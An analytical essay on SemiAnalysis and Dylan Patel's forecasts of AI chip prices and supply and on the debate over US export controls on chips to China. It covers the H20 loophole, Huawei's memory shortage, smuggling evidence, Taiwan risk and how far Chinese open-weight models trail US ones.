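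456X Semi-AI says the cut is mainly in price. The 2030 figures fit that well, since forecast spending falls by 40% but the forecast area of processor silicon falls by only 15%. Spending per unit of area therefore drops by about 29%, which means lower prices account for roughly two-thirds of the cut and lower volume for one-third. The claim is weaker for 2028, when the forecast for HBM falls by 30%, slightly more than the forecast for spending. Cailianshe, a Chinese financial news service, reported some of the prices behind the revision: SemiAnalysis now expects Nvidia's future Feynman chip to sell for about $98,000 instead of $110,000, and its successor for $118,000 instead of $191,000.

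The argument for an EUV ceiling mostly holds under the lower forecast. Silicon area still grows by 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, so chipmakers would need many more machines. The forecast for power demand in 2030 falls by a third, but about 60% of that drop comes from chips that SemiAnalysis now expects to draw less electricity than it had assumed, so computing capacity doesn't fall by as much as power demand.

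Patel's claims about lasting scarcity are less well supported. If chip supply were the main limit until 2030, sellers should be able to keep prices high. But SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue by as much as 66% for the final year covered. Competition from Google's and Amazon's chips may explain some of the fall, but the price falls begin with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only a few months earlier, Patel had said that memory would be short for years and that the market could still double or triple.

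Patel now gives much more weight to financing. In March he said that investors who had doubted OpenAI's ability to pay for its deals had changed their minds once it raised the funds. By November his firm still expected the labs to earn more than most investors thought they would, but it recognised that data centres get built only if those investors agree to finance them. A forecast of how much will be built can therefore be too high even if it is right about what compute is worth.

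Prices began to fall within weeks. In April SemiAnalysis had launched an index of H100 rental prices under the headline "The Great GPU Shortage". In late November it told clients it saw signs of a "broader pricing cooldown". According to Parekh, SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12, and Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s.

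The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) that contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300, both Blackwell chips, fell by 10% in November. SemiAnalysis doesn't read this as weaker demand. It said that contracts of up to three years had been so rare for most of 2026 that their prices meant little, and that new supply for 2027 then let buyers negotiate. That supply included about 300 megawatts that overseas customers could no longer rent under the new US export rules.

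Elon Musk replied that rental prices were falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast networking, and that prices for large, well-connected clusters were still rising sharply. Musk has an interest in that being true, since his company SpaceX rents out chips and wants to rent more. If he is right, the price cuts mostly help start-ups, while the biggest labs still compete for the compute they need for training.

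## China's chips and the case for export controls

Dylan Patel thinks export controls help the United States only if AI changes society soon. On Fridman's podcast in February 2025, he said that if economies kept growing at 2% or 3% a year, it would be "really dumb" to cut China off and give up the money. He added that if AI made little difference over the next five or ten years, controls would guarantee that China won in the long run.

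Nathan Lambert explained that export controls reduce Nvidia's and TSMC's sales to China, which leaves them less money to develop the next generation of chips. China is spending heavily on its own industry, and could end up making more chips than the rest of the world and selling them to everybody. That would take many years. If AI transforms the economy and the military before then, the country with more compute gets more of the benefit, and Patel expects its lead to compound.

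Patel focuses on compute because he sees no other American advantage as large. China has more science and engineering graduates than the US, and it adds electricity so quickly that it could build the world's largest data centre if it had the chips. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024), Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala had already called compute the only major ingredient of powerful AI that the US could stop from spreading. He expects controls to limit how widely China can use good models, but not to prevent it from training them.

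In March 2026 Patel restated the argument in terms of profit. If US data centres earn high returns, the US economy grows faster and China, which hasn't built on that scale, falls behind. If the returns are mediocre, China has time to complete its own supply chain and outbuild everyone. Dwarkesh Patel summed this up as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins." Dylan Patel agreed, but said he didn't know what "fast timelines" meant and that the US could win without AGI.

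This version only requires AI to be very profitable, but it is a weaker argument for export controls. High returns explain why the US should build data centres, but they don't show that it should refuse to sell chips to China. To justify that refusal, Patel still needs the earlier claim that a temporary lead in compute turns into a lasting one.

### DeepSeek and the H20

High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, announced a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021, before the export controls began. SemiAnalysis thinks the group has roughly 50,000 GPUs, and Patel estimated that around 10,000 of them are H800s. The company has never published a total. DeepSeek's V3 used only about 2,000 GPUs in its main training run, but if the 50,000 estimate is roughly right, the model is weak evidence that a lab can reach the frontier with very little compute.

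DeepSeek's engineers worked around the H800's slow chip-to-chip links by writing their own low-level code to manage communication. They had more trouble serving customers. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that DeepSeek deliberately ran its R1 reasoning model slowly to save compute. That fits Patel's view that controls limit the use of AI more than its development.

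The H20 partly undid this. On paper it has about a third of the H100's calculating speed, though Patel put the real figure at half or even 60%. Its links to other chips are as fast as the H100's, and it has more memory, which is also faster. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI chips, explained on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that US rules didn't limit memory speed, so Nvidia fitted the best memory available.

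Memory matters most when a model generates its answer. The model processes a prompt all at once, which depends mostly on calculating speed, but it generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about all the text so far. A reasoning model may generate tens of thousands of tokens before its answer, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of generating text, so the H20 helps labs improve models as well as run them.

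Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) noticed the loophole early. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, they reported that one of the new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Patel later told Fridman that Nvidia had just cancelled its H20 orders for 2025, and guessed that the company expected new restrictions. The ban came about two months later.

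### Huawei's shortage of memory

Huawei's Ascend is China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes it on a 7 nm process, and Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processors from TSMC in violation of US rules. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could get enough processors but was about to run out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between Washington announcing its HBM controls and enforcing them. Huawei's best chip at the time, the 910C, needs about eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million chips. The Chinese memory maker CXMT could make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 more. SemiAnalysis therefore expected Huawei's output to fall from 805,000 Ascend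 chips in 2025 to around 300,000 in 2026, whereas with plenty of HBM that output could have passed 5 million.

Samsung's rush also shows how much a month's notice can weaken export controls. Japan and the Netherlands often match US equipment controls six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of machines. Patel and his colleagues wanted allies to act together and Washington to blacklist CXMT.

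In March 2026 Patel said that Huawei might well make better AI chips than Nvidia if it could use TSMC's factories. He doesn't think Huawei's engineers are holding it back. By his account, the company released a 7 nm AI chip two months before Google and four months before Nvidia, and it has strong software engineers, AI researchers and networking technology. Nobody can test the claim about TSMC, but it explains why he cares so much about who can use which factory.

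### Chinese lithography by 2030

All of China's 7 nm and 14 nm production relied on ASML's DUV machines as of March 2026. Patel was confident that China would make DUV machines entirely from domestic parts by 2030. He also expected it to have working EUV machines by then, but not many. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working EUV machine to mass production.

Dylan Patel suggested that China might make about 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, compared with the hundreds that ASML makes now, and called the estimate "a shot in the dark". Chinese toolmakers still buy some lenses and other precision parts from Japan, and he finds it hard to see into their supply chain. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him when China might make more chips than everyone else combined, he wouldn't name a year, saying the error bars were too large by 2035. But he saw no reason why China wouldn't catch up if AI developed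 slowly enough.

Export controls are worthwhile if AI becomes important before China can supply its own chips. Patel has only a rough idea of when China will be able to do that, which is a serious gap in the argument.

### The risk to Taiwan

Patel told Fridman that the "big risk" of controls is a Chinese move against Taiwan, because the less access China has to advanced chips, the more likely it is to decide that nobody should have them. He added that he isn't really a geopolitical analyst. Lambert replied that China depends on exports and would suffer too.

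In March 2026 Patel estimated that without Taiwan, the world could add only 10 to 20 gigawatts of compute a year, from Intel and Samsung, instead of the hundreds he expects by 2030. Flying TSMC's engineers out wouldn't solve this, because they would need years to rebuild the factories elsewhere, and the machines for those factories contain Taiwanese chips. Patel also thinks TSMC's fab in Arizona would stop producing within a couple of years without the company's research centre in Hsinchu.

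China would then have a more complete chip industry than anyone else, so export controls meant to protect the US lead in compute could help destroy it. Patel gives no probability for this, and China has reasons unrelated to chips for wanting Taiwan, so it's hard to say how much the risk should count against controls.

### The case for selling to China

Jensen Huang thinks the US keeps its influence when the world builds on American technology. In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said the logic of export controls led the US to cede telecom networks to Huawei and ZTE, according to Ray Data Co's notes, *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026). He puts China at about 40% of the world's technology industry. If Chinese developers write their software for Huawei's chips, other countries have more reason to buy those chips. ITIF, a US technology think tank, says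 in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that developers who switch may not want to switch back, and that sales to China also pay for American research.

Huang also doubts that controls can hold China back. In Ray Data Co's *The Idea That China Can’t Have AI Chips Is Nonsense* (2026), he argues that a country with abundant energy can run more of its weaker chips and link them with light instead of copper. Patel agrees that China has plenty of electricity, but spare power doesn't help much if Huawei can't get the memory to finish its chips.

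The bigger difficulty is that China has to want to depend on Nvidia. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the H200 sales, said within a week of the decision that China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Every reversal in US policy strengthens the case against buying. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, ETO's study of the debate inside China, found that opponents of buying pointed to the H20 as proof that Washington could withdraw access at any time.

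Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, also supported the H200 sales, which he saw as a return to longstanding US policy. In February 2026, Patel described Thompson's position as selling China access to AI models but not equipment, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026). If China buys tens of billions of dollars of lithography machines, it can earn hundreds of billions from the chips and AI they make possible. If it pays for models by the token, more of the profit stays in the US. This position avoids a weakness in Huang's argument, because China gets something useful without the means to replace it.

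Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, puts more weight on how Chinese industry has responded. He argues that controls pushed Huawei, foundries and toolmakers to work together on problems they used to solve by buying foreign equipment. Patel's research partly supports this. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but was the world's fourth-largest buyer by 2024, and it set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Patel also told Fridman that China had sped up production of older types of chips, used in cars and keyboards, because it feared losing access to those too.

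### The case for strict controls

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Huawei's progress shows that controls work. His paper *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written after the H200 decision of December 2025, compares the total processing power of the chips Huawei and Nvidia make. Even on assumptions generous to Huawei, it would produce 5% of Nvidia's total in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and McGuire expected them to be 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

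McGuire's assumptions are generous to Huawei for 2026 but not for 2025. He assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and called that double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had already forecast 805,000. For 2026 he assumed 2 million, while SemiAnalysis forecast around 300,000, which would put Huawei's share below 1%. Huang has said Huawei ships "millions" of chips a year, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's forecast, but even 2 million would give Huawei only the 4% share McGuire estimated.

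Chinese companies can use far more compute than Huawei's chips provide. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad made up almost half of China's AI compute. SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is a small part of the capacity the US adds in a year, but not far below OpenAI's total in early 2026.

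Some of the evidence for smuggling is in public trade statistics. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so Taiwanese servers that pass through Malaysia or Indonesia count toward the total only in China's figures. Those figures also include ordinary servers, which are legal. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips.

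McGuire warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 reached mainland China. That is too few to test either McGuire's fear or Huang's hope that legal sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimated the ratio of US compute to Chinese firms' compute in 2030 under a looser and a strict export policy, counting the chips Chinese firms rent. The looser policy lets Chinese firms rent American chips through US cloud companies. The strict one closes off smuggling, rental and H200 sales.

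| US policy | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is right that strict controls make China's chip industry succeed and looser ones hold it back, the US would have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy. But in 2027 it would have 12 times as much under strict controls and 7 times as much under looser ones. This is close to Patel's point about timing, that strict controls give the US a bigger lead for a few years, which matters a lot only if those years are decisive.

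### What Patel would sell

In September 2025, Patel and his colleagues accepted the sale of the H20 to China but opposed rushing to offer the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. They wanted Washington to allow better chips only once China could ship large numbers of chips comparable to the H20E, an H20 with extra memory.

He doesn't appear to have publicly judged the H200 decision. By his September test, the decision came too early. The H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, and his firm expected Huawei's output to shrink. According to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), however, the administration concluded that the sale carried less risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems.

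Patel looks more favorably on letting Chinese labs rent chips. In February 2026 his position was closer to Thompson's than to that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who opposes selling China either chips or access to models. That November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) went further in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, arguing that when Chinese labs rent chips outside China, American companies earn the profit, and the US can watch what the labs do and cut them off almost instantly. They supported some restrictions, such as those in the MATCH Act, a bill aimed at chipmaking equipment, but opposed a separate bill against remote access. A week later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access.

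Renting chips to Chinese labs is in tension with his case for export controls. The labs can train advanced models on rented chips, as he and his colleagues acknowledged in 2025, so renting narrows the compute gap he wants to preserve. Washington can cut off their access, but that makes up for the narrower gap only if it does so before the models are finished. Many of the benefits he lists also go to chip and cloud companies, the kind of business that buys his data.

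### Have American and Chinese models diverged?

In March 2026 Patel predicted that American models would pull further ahead because US labs were adding compute much faster than Chinese labs. He also expected the lead to grow because US labs were starting to sell finished work without showing the model's reasoning, which makes it harder for Chinese labs to train on American models' output. He thought GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had already widened the gap.

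In August, however, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which Patel co-wrote for his own firm, said that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reported Mozilla's estimate of that gap. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download.

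The Chinese company Moonshot then launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both at 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before. In November Alibaba said its new Qwen4-Max, which isn't open-weight, rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

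The lead changes with each release. By early December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), probably because US labs had since released stronger ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, avoided some of this noise by measuring how long open-weight models took to match an earlier frontier score. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, compared with 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model.

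The divergence hadn't appeared in public models nine months after Patel predicted it. But he said only that it would happen "at some point", and he expected the difference in compute to be largest at the end of 2027. American labs also hold back some of their strongest models, so the real gap is probably wider than the gap in these scores.

The scores also don't show that Chinese labs can manage without American chips. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the filings. If the November rule does cut off rented chips, the models Chinese labs release in 2027 will be a better test of Patel's prediction.
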